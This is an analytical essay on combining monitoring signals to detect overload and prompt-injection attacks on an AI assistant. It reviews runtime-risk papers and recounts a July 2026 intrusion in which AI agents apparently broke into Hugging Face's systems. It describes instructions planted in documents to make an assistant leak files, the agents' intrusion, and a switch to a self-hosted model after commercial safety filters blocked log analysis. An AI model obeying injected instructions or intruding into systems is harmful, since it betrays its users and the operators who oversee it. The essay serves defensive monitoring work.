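The rule relies on the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails. An average of independent Cauchy values has the same distribution as a single value, and so does an average of identical copies (*Trade-off between validity and efficiency of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence*, 2020). The calculation is therefore exact when the p-values are either independent or identical. In between, it is an approximation, which Liu and Xie found to be most accurate for very small p-values. Their proof assumes that each pair of underlying test statistics follows a joint normal distribution. Long,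 Li and colleagues (2021) showed in *The Cauchy Combination Test under Arbitrary Dependence Structures* that weaker assumptions are enough, and that six common models of dependence satisfy them.

However, the method gives almost no extra weight to agreement among signals. Four p-values of 0.135% combine to 0.135%. This is reasonable if the four signals all reflect the same fact, but it wastes evidence if they are independent. The method works best when a few signals among many are extreme. Long and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, it detects at least as much as a test based on the smallest p-value as the number of signals goes to infinity, but this offers little assurance to a company with only four signals.

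The Cauchy rule can also let an unusually low reading on one signal cancel an alarm on another. The low reading's p-value of 0.999 becomes −318, and the alarm's p-value of 0.001 becomes +318. If the other two p-values are 0.5, the combined p-value is also 0.5. A broken network connection could cause this by raising stalled time while stopping the requests that the anomaly detector would have flagged. Capping each p-value before the conversion, for example at 0.9, limits how much a low reading can offset an alarm.

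How often would a normal window look at least this bad, if the signals were independent?

| Rule | Bad window (3, 2, 3, 3) | One signal at 6, three at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest signal, corrected | Every 15 hours | Once in 2,400 years |
| Stouffer | Once in 500 years | Every 2.6 days |
| Fisher | Once in 68 years | Once in 34 years |
| Cauchy | Every 2 days | Once in 2,400 years |

A company that doesn't know which kind of trouble to expect could run both Stouffer's method, corrected for correlation, and the largest-signal rule, allowing each half the false alarm rate it would allow if it ran only one.

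### Learning the weights from labelled incidents

Logistic regression chooses the weights from past windows that engineers have labelled as stressed or normal. It turns a weighted sum into a probability *P* of stress:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = b_0 + b_1z_1 + \dots + b_kz_k$$

Suppose the fit gives *b*<sub>0</sub> = −5 and weights of 0.5 for anomalies, 0.4 for injection hits, 0.9 for stalled time and 0.6 for failures. A window with every signal at its usual level then has a 0.7% probability of stress. For the bad window, the right-hand side is −5 + 1.5 + 0.8 + 2.7 + 1.8 = 1.8, which gives a probability of 86%.

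Because the program fits all the weights together, it largely avoids double counting. If the company entered the failure count twice, the two copies would share the original weight. The method assumes that a given value of each signal adds the same amount to the left-hand side regardless of the other signals. If that assumption is wrong, for example because refused tool calls matter only when injection hits are also high, engineers need to add a term for the combination.

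The bigger problem is that the labelled data has too few attacks. If one window in 8,640 is under attack, or one a month, the company's ten labelled days contain a third of an attack window on average and most likely none. The regression is then fitted to stress from busy hours and faults, when injection hits rise only a little. It may therefore give those hits a weight near zero, and a quiet attack would get a low score.

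### Bayes' rule over named causes

A combined z of 5.5 doesn't show what is wrong. A window with stalled time and failures at 5 and the other two signals at 0.5 has the same total of 11, but the company would respond differently. To get a probability for each cause, it needs to know how often each cause produces each reading. Call a reading high if about 2% of normal windows reach it, which is roughly a z-score of 2. The following chances are invented:

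| High reading | Normal | Overload | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load (stalled time) | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Errors (failed requests) | 0.02 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Anomalies | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Injection hits | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.6 |

Suppose also that, over a longer record than the ten labelled days, 1 window in 100 was overloaded and 1 in 8,640 was under attack. Bayes' rule multiplies the base rate of each cause *c* by the chance of each reading *r* under that cause, then divides by the total over all causes:

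$$P(c \mid r_1,\dots,r_k) = \frac{P(c)\,\prod_i P(r_i \mid c)}{\sum_{c'} P(c')\,\prod_i P(r_i \mid c')}$$

With all four readings high, the calculation is:

| Cause | Base rate | Chance of all four high | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.98988 | 0.00000016 | 0.00000016 | 0.3% |
| Overload | 0.01 | 0.00567 | 0.0000567 | 92.6% |
| Attack | 0.000116 | 0.0378 | 0.0000044 | 7.1% |

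The readings are 6.7 times as likely in an attack as in an overload, mostly because injection hits are 20 times as likely in an attack. But overloads are 86 times as common, so an overload is still about 13 times as probable. If attacks were ten times as common as the company believes, the probability of an attack would be 43%. Nobody knows the base rate of attacks well, so the company should repeat the calculation with several values.

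If only anomalies and injection hits are high, the probability of an attack is 5.9%, close to the previous figure. The most likely explanation is now a normal window, at 93.5%, and the probability of overload is less than 1%. The company might therefore investigate both windows for an attack, but it has reason to add servers only in the window where all four readings are high.

Bayes' rule in this form assumes that the signals are independent once the cause is known. Load and errors can still rise together, because an overload causes both. Suppose the company installs a second injection classifier that always agrees with the first. Counting its hit as new evidence raises the probability of an attack from 7.1% to 61%, although the second classifier adds no information. The company should combine such signals into one before applying the rule.

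The rule also divides all the probability among the listed causes, and this list omits faults. Suppose faults affect 1 window in 1,000 and give the four readings chances of 0.5, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.03. Adding them to the list gives a fault a probability of 6.2%, almost the same as the new 6.7% for an attack. Without a row for faults, the company would attribute nearly every broken server to overload. A row for unknown causes, with broad guesses for the chances, at least keeps the other causes from looking too certain.

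### Tracking a hidden state over time

An overload that was probable five minutes ago is probably still going on. A hidden Markov model uses this by treating the cause as a state that persists or changes from window to window. It repeats two steps:

1. **Predict.** Multiply the previous probability of each state by the chance of moving from it to each state, and add up the results. They replace the base rates.
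2. **Update.** Apply Bayes' rule to the new readings.

Suppose an overload lasts 12 windows on average and an attack lasts 6, and both give way to normal operation. An overload then has an 11/12 chance of continuing into the next window, and an attack a 5/6 chance. If all four readings stay high, the probabilities develop like this:

| Consecutive windows with all four high | Overload | Attack |
|---|---|---|
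| 1 | 92.6% | 7.1% |
| 2 | 68.1% | 31.9% |
| 3 | 26.1% | 73.9% |

Each window again favours an attack, and after 15 minutes the repeated evidence outweighs the base rate. This is useful if the injection hits in each window come from new attempts. However, the model treats readings from different windows as independent once the state is known. If one customer spends those 15 minutes uploading articles about prompt injection, the hits in all three windows have a single harmless source, and the model counts it three times. Counting only hits from accounts and documents that didn't appear in the previous window would help.

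### CENTRY

*CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) proposes a much more ambitious hidden-state model for AI systems. It uses only the monitored system's inputs and actions to estimate four hidden quantities. One changes quickly and describes the current interaction, and the other three change slowly and describe risk from the system's datasets, hardware and model. Each estimate is a bell curve with a mean and a spread that measures its uncertainty.

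In each cycle, CENTRY predicts the next interaction, then measures surprise as −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to what happened. It updates the hidden quantities and converts each slow one into a rating between 0 and 1. A rating above its limit leads to a change in the corresponding component, such as a switch to a safer model. CENTRY then adjusts its own parameters before the next cycle. Because surprise is only a sign of an anomaly, CENTRY never chooses a response from surprise alone.

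Banerjee and Raju give the example of an assistant that answers clinicians' questions about medication. CENTRY assigns a probability of 0.96 to a cautious answer, but the assistant confidently says that no special review is needed and cites no source. The surprise is −ln 0.04, or 3.2, which is above the limit of 2.5. The estimate of dataset risk has a mean of 0.50 and a spread of 0.25. Its rating, the probability that the true value is above zero, is 0.977. The ratings for hardware and the model are 0.011 and 0.036. CENTRY therefore turns off an unreliable document source and requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant may give a confident answer. It predicts that the dataset rating will fall to 0.02.

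As the paper states, all of these inputs are assumptions, including the estimates that single out the dataset and the equation that makes the remedy work. The example shows how to do the arithmetic, but not that CENTRY would find the right cause. The remedy would also leave investigators with almost as many answers to check. If 4% of normal answers are of the unusual kind, 4% exceed the surprise limit, and the predicted share after the remedy is 3.9%.

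Finding the right component is possible only if each one leaves a distinguishable trace in the interactions. If a memory shortage and a weaker model both make answers shorter, no amount of data on answer length can separate them. Even in the ideal case, where a single component changes and the traces don't overlap, Banerjee and Raju's limit on the chance of blaming the wrong one is

$$7\,e^{-m^2/8}$$

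Here *m* is the size of the change relative to the noise. For *m* = 3 the formula gives 2.3, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. The limit falls to 5% only when the change is about 6.3 times the noise. Smaller changes need repeated observations. For *m* = 1, about 40 independent interactions are enough for 95% confidence, but consecutive requests in one conversation are far from independent. The true error may be well below these limits.

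CENTRY's three components also fit the fictional company's question poorly. None of them represents an attacker, so CENTRY might attribute an instruction hidden in a retrieved document to the dataset. Banerjee and Raju say that users could add components for external tools or the deployment setting. At runtime the model infers its ratings from interactions and its own past interventions, so stalled time would count directly only if the company included it among the observations.

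The paper has 28 theorems but no experiments on a real or simulated system, and Banerjee and Raju list the lack of validation on large AI systems or benchmarks as a limitation. The theorems hold only under conditions that an operator would have to check, such as accurate probabilities and interventions that work. Banerjee and Raju suggest a good test, which is to degrade one component on purpose and see whether its rating rises while the others stay the same. Until somebody reports such a test, the fictional company has more reason to trust its small table of causes, because it can at least find the table's errors by hand.

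### The Inference Headroom Ratio

Reinertsen (2026), in *Inference Headroom Ratio*, condenses a system's condition into a single ratio:

$$\text{IHR} = \frac{C}{U+K}$$

*C* is the system's capacity to draw reliable conclusions, *U* is the uncertainty of its environment, and *K* is its constraint load, such as limits on retraining. A high ratio means the system has capacity to spare. The aim is to detect trouble while accuracy still looks normal, much as operators can use a measure of spare capacity to predict an overload before requests fail.

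In the first of three simulations, Reinertsen fixed *C* at 1, drew *U* and *K* at random 400 times, and calculated accuracy as

$$0.96 - 0.22\,U - 0.18\,K - 0.28\,UK + \text{noise}$$

A trial counted as a collapse if accuracy fell below 0.74. Every trial with a ratio below about 0.9 collapsed, and no trial with a ratio above 1.45 did. On a logistic curve fitted to the results, the probability of collapse is 50% at a ratio of 1.19, which Reinertsen takes as the critical threshold.

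This threshold mostly restates the accuracy formula. Without the noise, the formula implies that every trial with a ratio below 0.98 must collapse and every trial above 1.19 must survive. Reinertsen addresses the objection that the result is built in by replying that the sharp transition doesn't follow from a linear model of accuracy. But a fixed cut-off on a smooth formula with little noise will produce a sharp transition, whether or not the formula describes any real system. The fitted curve is also too shallow. Among trials with ratios between 1.05 and 1.45, 26% collapsed, but the curve gives a 47% chance of collapse at their average ratio.

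In another simulation, uncertainty and constraints grew over 150 steps, and a controller raised *C* whenever the ratio fell below 1.20. Over 300 runs, the collapse rate fell from 79.4% to 58.7%. This is a drop of 20.7 percentage points, or 26.1% of the original rate, although the paper in places gives it as 26.1 percentage points. In a single run that Reinertsen examined, *C* rose from 1.15 to its upper limit of 1.80 by the end.

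The accuracy formula doesn't contain *C*, so under it the controller could not have prevented any collapse. The reported rates instead agree with the logistic curve from the first simulation, which gives 58.6% at the controlled runs' average ratio of 1.139. If Reinertsen used that curve to decide which cases collapsed, the controller succeeded because the simulation defined a higher ratio as safer.

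The only evidence for the ratio comes from simulation. Reinertsen set *C*, *U* and *K* by hand and says the most pressing open problem is how to estimate them in real systems. They would also need a common unit, since it makes no sense to add a measure of drift to a number of retraining restrictions. If all three were in requests per second, the ratio would be capacity divided by demand, which operators already use. The fictional company has no reason to set an alarm at 1.19.

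The remaining simulation shows how a ratio can mislead when its denominator is very small. As Reinertsen increased the noise, the collapse rate appeared to fall from 66% to 57%, and the average ratio rose from 1.07 to 1.99. The noise sometimes pushed *U* or *K* below zero, and the program replaced those values with 0.001. Dividing by such a small number produced enormous ratios, which Reinertsen identifies as an artefact. A real monitor could have the same problem if a failed sensor reported zero uncertainty, because the system would look very safe when the operator knew little about it.

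### Missing readings

A missing reading is unknown, and entering it as zero can prevent an alarm. Suppose the injection classifier crashes during the bad window and its counter shows 0 hits. If the program treats that zero as a real count, it computes a z-score of −2.5. With pairwise correlations of 0.5, the combined *Z* falls to 2.06, below the alarm threshold of 3. Using only the three available signals, and the standard deviation for a sum of three, gives 9/√6, or 3.67, which triggers the alarm.

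Entering a z-score of 0 is a milder form of the same mistake, because it records an average reading from the classifier when there was no reading. Logistic regression needs a value for every signal, so the company should fit a separate version without each signal that is likely to fail.

In Bayes' rule, the company simply omits the missing factor. With load, errors and anomalies high, the probability of an attack depends on how it treats the injection reading:

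| Injection reading | Probability of attack |
|---|---|
| High | 7.1% |
| Missing, treated as unknown | 0.4% |
| Missing, treated as not high | 0.2% |

The best single estimate is 0.4%, but the missing reading could have moved the probability anywhere from 0.2% to 7.1%. An engineer should see that range next to the estimate, along with the name of the missing signal. In a hidden-state model, the company skips the missing signal's part of the update. If every signal is missing, it runs only the prediction step, and the probabilities drift back towards the base rates. An hour without data will therefore make an attack look less and less likely, even if it is still going on.

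The company can also treat a missing reading as a signal, because an overloaded server may stop sending measurements and an intruder may switch off the program that collects them. Suppose the classifier's report is missing in 0.1% of normal windows, 5% of overloads and 20% of attacks. If the other three readings are high, its absence raises the probability of an attack from 0.4% to 1.5%. To use this signal, the monitor has to record whether a zero means the classifier found nothing or never ran. Regularly sending a test message that contains a known injection would show which, because a working classifier should always count at least that one.

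## Turning the estimate into a risk figure and a response

The fictional company estimates a 7.1% probability that its bad window is an attack. To decide what to do, its engineers also need to know how much harm an attack could cause, how well the protections against it are currently working, and the downsides of each response.

Safety engineers usually assess risk before a system goes into service, by assuming the worst conditions it might meet. A car designed this way has to drive at all times as if fog had halved the range of its sensors. *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (Schneider, Reich and colleagues, 2024) proposes that automated vehicles and machines do part of the assessment while they run. The machine repeatedly monitors its surroundings and its own condition, assesses the risk and its remaining capabilities, plans, and acts. The car could then drive faster in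 clear air and slow down in fog. The paper describes a research programme, some parts of which already exist, so it is more useful as a source for the structure of the calculation than as evidence that the calculation works.

### Bow-tie diagrams

Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2021) worked out a version of the risk calculation in *ReSonAte*, a program that estimates an autonomous vehicle's risk while the vehicle is moving. It starts from a bow-tie diagram that engineers draw before deployment. The diagram shows threats on the left, the "top event" (the moment when control is lost) in the middle, and harmful consequences on the right. Barriers on the connecting lines can stop a threat from becoming a top event, or a top event from becoming a consequence.

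For the fictional assistant, the threat could be an attacker who plants 200 instructions in documents over half an hour. The injection classifier and the model's own tendency to ignore such instructions are the barriers on the left. The top event is an attempt by the assistant to email a customer's file to a stranger. On the right, a check of the recipient's address is the last barrier before the file leaks. Suppose that the classifier normally catches 90% of injected instructions, but catches only half when the servers are overloaded, because documents go through unchecked if the check times out:

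| | Healthy servers | Overloaded servers |
|---|---|---|
| Injected instructions | 200 | 200 |
| Left after the classifier | 20 | 100 |
| Left after the model ignores 98% | 0.4 | 2 |
| Left after the recipient check stops 95% | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| Expected loss at 1,000 units per leaked file | 20 | 100 |

The same attack does five times as much expected harm when the servers are overloaded, because the load weakens a barrier. The risk therefore rises with both the probability of attack and the load in the stress estimate.

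ReSonAte does this calculation with frequencies. If *R* is how often an event happens and *P*(*b*<sub>i</sub>|*s*) is the probability that barrier *i* works in the current state *s*, then

$$R(\text{consequence}\mid s) = R(\text{threat}\mid s)\,\prod_i \bigl(1-P(b_i\mid s)\bigr)$$

The state includes known faults, conditions such as rain, and the outputs of monitors such as an anomaly detector. When several threats can cause the same top event, ReSonAte adds up their contributions.

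The barrier probabilities come from simulation. Hartsell and colleagues run many scenes that contain only one threat and count how often the top event follows. If it follows in *k* of *n* scenes with a given fault, they estimate the barrier's chance of success as

$$P(b\mid s) = 1-\frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

Three failures in 20 scenes give an estimated 82% chance that the barrier works. No failures in 20 give 95%, which is more sensible than concluding that the barrier never fails. The method estimates the effect of each fault separately and then multiplies the effects together. With six yes-or-no faults, this takes 12 estimates, whereas estimating every combination separately would take 64. The shortcut assumes that the faults occur independently of each other among scenes where the barrier worked, and also among scenes where it failed.

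The main formula also assumes that the barriers fail independently in a given state, which is risky for software that shares servers. Suppose the company's servers have an even chance of being overloaded, and an overload raises the failure rates of both the classifier and the recipient check from 10% to 90%. Each barrier then fails half the time on average, and multiplying those averages gives 25% as the share of instructions that pass both. The true share is 41%, the average of 1% without an overload and 81% with one. ReSonAte's published formula for an uncertain state makes this error because it averages over the possible states once for the top event and again for the barriers after it. The experiments avoided the error by treating the state as known. A company that has only probabilities for overload and attack should calculate the whole chain for each state first and average at the end.

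### Tests on a car and an underwater vehicle

Hartsell and colleagues tested ReSonAte mainly on a simulated car steered by a neural network that used camera images. The threats were pedestrians and other vehicles, the top event was approaching one of them too fast, and the last barrier was a radar-based emergency brake. Six detectors checked for blurred or blocked camera images, and a seventh monitor measured how much the scene differed from the training images. Rain made the radar noisier, so the brake's estimated chance of success fell as rain increased.

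In 608 simulated drives, ReSonAte's estimated collision rate rose and fell with the number of collisions, but it was too high when it exceeded one collision per minute. The estimate was compared with a fixed rate of 0.829 collisions per minute, the average over the same drives. This was a demanding comparison because nobody could have known that average beforehand. The log-likelihood, which measures how well probabilities fit what happened, was −709.8 for ReSonAte and −740.7 for the fixed rate. The paper calls the difference of 30.9 a likelihood ratio, but it is the logarithm of one. Averaged over the 608 drives, ReSonAte gave the actual outcome about 5% more probability than the fixed rate did. This is strong evidence that ReSonAte has some skill, but the improvement on a typical drive was small.

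The car crashes nearly once a minute, so it also produces plenty of data. Hartsell and colleagues point out that in a finished product harm usually comes from rare combinations of faults and conditions, which random simulation seldom produces. The fictional company likewise may never see enough leaked files to check the figure of 0.1 per attack, but it can test each barrier separately by planting harmless instructions and counting how many get through.

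The second test used a simulated underwater robot inspecting a pipeline. When one of its thrusters dropped to 60% efficiency, the estimated chance of a collision rose to 25%. The robot redistributed the work among its thrusters, and the estimate fell to 15%. The paper describes this result as preliminary, with validation over many runs still under way.

ReSonAte's own calculation takes 0.3 milliseconds, but the monitors that supply its inputs take much longer. They are meant to make braking safer, but in the car they lengthened each processing step from 24 to 217 milliseconds, which would delay braking.

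### Designing a detector for the lowest risk

*Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems* (Yuhas and Easwaran, 2023) includes this delay in the design. Its simulated car brakes when an object detector finds an obstacle in the camera image, or when an out-of-distribution detector finds the image too unusual to trust. Both detectors share one small graphics processor and have to finish within a quarter of a second. A larger image makes either detector more accurate but slower, and work that misses the deadline is lost.

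The system can fail by missing a hazard, to which the researchers give a severity of 3 because it can cause a head-on collision, or by braking needlessly, which has a severity of 1 because another car may hit it from behind. The risk per image is

$$3\,P(\text{missed hazard}) + P(\text{needless braking})$$

A search program tried combinations of image size, detector type and alarm threshold to find the lowest total. The best system without an out-of-distribution detector had a risk of 0.6337, and the best with one had 0.2104, for about the same processor use. The paper calls this a 42.3% reduction, but 0.423 is the absolute difference between the two risks, and the relative reduction is 67%.

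The best combination gave the object detector an image 160 pixels square, down from 192 when it ran alone. This left time for the second detector, which could catch some of the hazards the first one missed. A team that tuned each program for its own accuracy would probably not have found this design. One type of out-of-distribution detector did worse in every experiment because it often missed the deadline.

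However, lower risk by this measure doesn't make the car usable. More than half of the remaining risk came from needless braking. The car would brake without reason on more than one image in ten, which at four images per second is at least once every two and a half seconds on average. This is partly because the researchers added heavy artificial rain to most of the test images. The result also depends on the 3-to-1 severities, and a designer who gave needless braking more weight would get a different detector.

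The fictional company faces an equivalent choice about whether to have a second language model check every request. This might catch more attacks, but in a busy hour the second model would compete with the assistant for GPUs. The company should choose the method that gives the lowest total risk under load, which may be a small classifier that always finishes its check.

### Correcting the risk figure with hand-checked cases

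Failure rates measured before deployment go out of date, and people can check only a few of the outcomes afterwards. Prediction-powered risk monitoring combines those few checks with an automatic judge that labels everything. The judge's errors on the hand-checked cases serve to correct its total:

$$\text{error rate} = \text{judge's rate on unchecked cases} + (\text{true rate} - \text{judge's rate})_{\text{checked cases}}$$

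Suppose a language model flags 4% of 10,000 requests as ones the assistant handled wrongly. Engineers check another 200 at random and find 10 errors, or 5%. The language model flagged six of those ten and no others, or 3% of the 200. The corrected error rate is 4% + (5% − 3%), or 6%.

Combining the judge's results with the 200 hand checks reduces the standard error of the estimate from 1.5 percentage points to 1.0. To get the same precision without the judge, the engineers would have to check about 470 requests. The estimate is right on average even if the judge is poor, as long as the checked requests are a random sample of the same traffic. But a poor judge saves little work, and the judges in Advani's test missed most false claims of success.

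To turn this into an alarm, the company calculates a cautious lower limit for the present error rate and an upper limit for the rate during testing. It raises the alarm if the lower limit is above the upper one, since chance is then an unlikely explanation. If the company checks every day, ordinary 95% limits will eventually produce a false alarm, so it needs wider limits that hold for all the checks together. This method can show within days that the assistant has become less reliable, but it is too slow to guide the response to one bad window.

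### When a 7% chance justifies a restriction

In the bad window the servers are stalling, so an attack would cost the company the 100 units in the right-hand column of the bow-tie table. Suppose that removing the assistant's email tool for half an hour costs 3 units in lost work and prevents 80% of the loss from an attack. The expected costs are:

| | Leave the tool on | Remove the tool |
|---|---|---|
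| Cost of the restriction | 0 | 3.0 |
| Expected loss from an attack | 7.1 | 1.4 |
| Total | 7.1 | 4.4 |

Removing the tool prevents an expected loss of 5.7 units at a cost of 3, so it is worthwhile, with a net gain of 2.7. In general, a restriction that costs *c* and prevents a share *r* of a loss *L* pays for itself when the probability of attack exceeds

$$p^* = \frac{c}{rL}$$

Here *p*\* is 3/(0.8 × 100), or 3.75%.

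An overload is still the most likely explanation of the window, at 92.6%. If an overload causes a loss of 2 units through slow answers, its expected loss is 1.9 units. This is about a quarter of the expected loss from an attack, because an attack is 13 times less likely but would cause 50 times the loss. A rule that always responds to the most probable cause would add servers and leave the email tool on.

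Whether the company needs to remove the tool also depends on how quickly it can add servers. If new servers were ready within a minute, the classifier would stop timing out, the loss from an attack would fall to about 20 units, and the break-even probability would rise to 18.75%. Removing the tool would then be unnecessary. If the servers take twenty minutes to start, the company should remove it in the meantime.

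The decision depends on numbers that nobody knows well. The 7.1% estimate assumes one attack window a month. If attack windows are rarer than about one every two months and the other chances are unchanged, the probability falls below the break-even point of 3.75%, and removing the tool would be wrong. Removing it would also be wrong if an attack caused a loss of 50 units instead of 100, because the break-even probability would then be 7.5%. An engineer can usually say whether attacks come closer to once a week or once a year, which may be enough to make the decision without knowing the exact rate.

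The calculation also helps when a reading is missing. If the injection classifier has crashed, the probability of an attack is 0.4%, or 1.5% if the company counts the crash as evidence of an attack. But the crash has removed a barrier, so an attack would now cause a loss of 200 units, and the break-even probability is 1.9%. Both estimates are below that, the second only narrowly, so the company should leave the email tool on and restart the classifier at once.

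### Graded responses

Removing a tool is only one possible response. Cheaper measures are worthwhile at lower probabilities, and expensive ones need stronger evidence. With invented costs, and a loss of 100 units from an attack, the company's options might be:

| Response | Cost | Share of loss prevented | Cheapest overall when the probability of attack is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 0 | 0% | below 1% |
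| Log full prompts and tool calls | 0.05 | 5% | 1% to 1.8% |
| Ask users to confirm each email | 0.5 | 30% | 1.8% to 5% |
| Remove the email tool | 3 | 80% | 5% to 60% |
| Pause the assistant | 15 | 100% | above 60% |

Removing the tool is better than doing nothing once the probability of an attack reaches 3.75%, but up to 5% asking users to confirm is better still. At 7.1%, removal is the best choice. If all four readings stayed high, the probability would rise to 31.9% in the second window and 73.9% in the third. The company would pause the assistant after 15 minutes, unless the loss still to come had shrunk by then.

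A person can be called at any of these levels, but needs time to understand the situation. Schneider and colleagues describe the same difficulty in cars that let the driver look away but require him to take over on request. Critics doubt that this is practical, because current sensors don't detect problems far enough ahead to give the driver enough time. This is a reason for the fictional company to page an engineer when the software removes the email tool, rather than when it is about to pause the whole service. The company can't page someone for every small rise, because engineers who get too many false alarms stop responding to alarms.

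Automatic responses should be easy to undo. Hartsell and colleagues describe stopping the car and surfacing the underwater robot as simple ways to reach a safe state. Pausing an assistant that answers questions about invoices is similar, but pausing one that a hospital relies on for urgent messages could cause harm. The cost column has to include such harm.

### Entering and leaving a restricted state

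Suppose the company removes the email tool whenever the probability of an attack is above 5% and restores it whenever the probability is lower. If successive windows give 4%, 6%, 4%, 7%, 4%, 3% and 1%, the tool disappears and returns twice within half an hour, and customers lose half-finished work each time. If the company restores the tool only when the probability falls below 2%, the tool disappears and returns only once. Using one threshold to enter a state and a lower one to leave it is called hysteresis. Household thermostats use it to keep the boiler from switching on and off every few seconds.

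Goujon (2026), in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, proposes hysteresis for software agents that manage a company's computer systems. An agent may reverse its last decision only if the reversal improves its objective by at least a set amount. The idea comes from control theory, where switching too quickly between settings can make a system unstable even if each setting is stable on its own. In an example, he calculates that a required improvement of 10%, with eight possible settings, would keep a system in each setting for about 12 seconds on average. He suggests starting with 30 seconds to five minutes for finance, but acknowledges that this range doesn't follow from the example, and he didn't measure it on a real system. He also warns that waiting too long to react can itself cause or amplify swings.

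In Goujon, either of two responsible people can immediately restrict what the agents may do, but both must approve in advance any change that allows more. Similarly, the fictional company could let its software remove the email tool automatically but require an engineer to restore it. An attacker then couldn't get the tool back by going quiet for ten minutes, but a false alarm at night would leave it unavailable until an engineer looked at the alarm.

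A response can also remove the signs that it is still needed. Once the email tool is off, the permission system has no suspicious emails to refuse, so the number of failed requests may drop even if the attack continues. To decide whether to restore the tool, the company should use signals that the restriction doesn't affect, such as injection hits in incoming documents.

Waiting for a second signal avoids some false alarms, but how much it loses depends on how quickly the harm occurs. If the loss from an attack accumulates evenly over six windows, waiting one window gives up a sixth of the 80 units that the restriction could save. At a probability of 7.1%, that is an expected loss of 0.95 units. Waiting saves the 3 units lost to the restriction when the suspicion proves groundless in the meantime, so it is worthwhile if at least a third of such suspicions clear up within five minutes. If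 a single email could do all the damage in the first window, the company should act on the first signal, because waiting would add an expected loss of 5.7 units and could never save more than 3.

### When automatic responses work against each other

Goujon gives a hypothetical example in which two reasonable responses combine to cause an outage. A security layer misclassifies a legitimate traffic peak as an attack and filters it. The layer that manages capacity detects less traffic and removes servers. The security layer then releases the traffic it had held back, and the remaining servers can't handle it.

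With numbers for the fictional company, the sequence could be:

1. Traffic rises from 33 to 45 requests per second. The servers can handle 50.
2. The security filter blocks 25 requests per second, so only 20 reach the servers.
3. The scaling program keeps capacity at one and a half times the traffic it sees, so it cuts the servers to 30 requests per second.
4. The filter recognises its mistake and lets everything through. The servers receive 45 requests per second and can handle 30.

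Retries can then keep the overload going after its cause is gone. The stress estimate would also be misleading at each step. It would show a possible attack at the first, calm at the third and a severe overload at the fourth, although the customers had behaved normally throughout.

Goujon requires the other agents concerned to agree to serious actions, but he classes the actions in this example as less serious, so only hysteresis applies. Hysteresis would slow the sequence without correcting the wrong traffic figure, and the scaling program would still remove the servers if the filter stayed on long enough. A better remedy is to give the scaling program a count of all arriving requests, including those the filter blocks. The company could also forbid the program to reduce capacity while a filter is active, and have the filter release traffic gradually. During a real attack, these rules would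 leave some servers idle, which costs money but harms no customers.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI models broke into production systems at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026), its anomaly detection uses a language model to separate real signals from daily noise, and it detected the intrusion by correlating several signals.

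The company's later technical timeline described its alarms less favourably. According to the summary in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), several security layers, including runtime analysis and the system that collects security logs, had produced signals. But nothing had raised the severity of the alerts as it should have, and the signals weren't combined while the attack was running. Both accounts can be true if the correlation worked, but too late to prevent the damage.

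The recovered actions run from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July, according to the extract in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The earliest took place on other organisations' systems. The intruders spent roughly two and a half days inside Hugging Face's own infrastructure, according to the passages quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, so detection took at most about that long. Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't give the time a person was first alerted, so it's unclear how much of the delay was the software recognising the attack and how much was people responding.

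The volume of activity explains part of the difficulty. Investigators recovered about 17,600 actions, of which 7,677 took place on Saturday 11 July, according to noze's summary. Even that day, they averaged only about 27 every five minutes, and most achieved nothing. The defenders had to connect thousands of weak signals from different systems. A stress estimate that reset every five minutes could easily have missed them. One that also accumulated suspicious events for each account and machine over several days would have had a better chance of detecting them, though nobody has published such a test on Hugging Face's data.

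After the intrusion, Hugging Face closed the entry points, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and tightened the controls on what may run on its servers. It also changed its alerting so that a high-severity signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This fixes the last step of the response, but it helps only if the software assigns the right severity. According to noze's summary, that was the step that failed.

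During the investigation, Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial language models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own machines, and finished in hours an analysis that it says would usually take days. The company now advises others to choose and test a model they can run themselves before an incident.

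## Testing how often the alarms are wrong

Hugging Face's software produced alerts during the intrusion but rated their severity too low. Rating every suspicious alert as severe would have been a poor solution, because attacks are so rare that even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms.

### Axelsson's calculation

Let *B* be the base rate of attacks, *D* the detection rate and *F* the false alarm rate. Over many windows, a share *BD* are under attack and set off the alarm, and a share (1 − *B*)*F* are normal but set it off anyway. Precision, the share of alarms that are right, follows from Bayes' rule:

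$$\text{precision} = \frac{BD}{BD+(1-B)F}$$

Axelsson (1999) introduces the problem with a medical test in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The test is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Among a million people, 99 of the 100 sick ones test positive, but so do 9,999 healthy ones. A patient with a positive result therefore has only about a 1% chance of being ill. People who commit the base-rate fallacy overlook how rare the disease is and tend to guess much higher.

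Axelsson then imagined a small computer network that writes a million log records a day and suffers two attempted intrusions, each of which affects about ten records. Counting ten records as one event, two of the day's 100,000 events are intrusions. An extended version of the paper, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), repeats his results:

| False alarm rate per event | False alarms per day | Detection rate | Precision |
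|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 100% | 66% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 70% | 58% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 100% | 2% |

Missing 30% of the intrusions lowers precision by only eight percentage points, while a hundredfold increase in false alarms makes nearly every alarm wrong. Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit an intrusion detector's usefulness more than missed attacks do. He assumed two intrusions a day because measured figures were hard to find, but the conclusion holds whenever attacks are rare.

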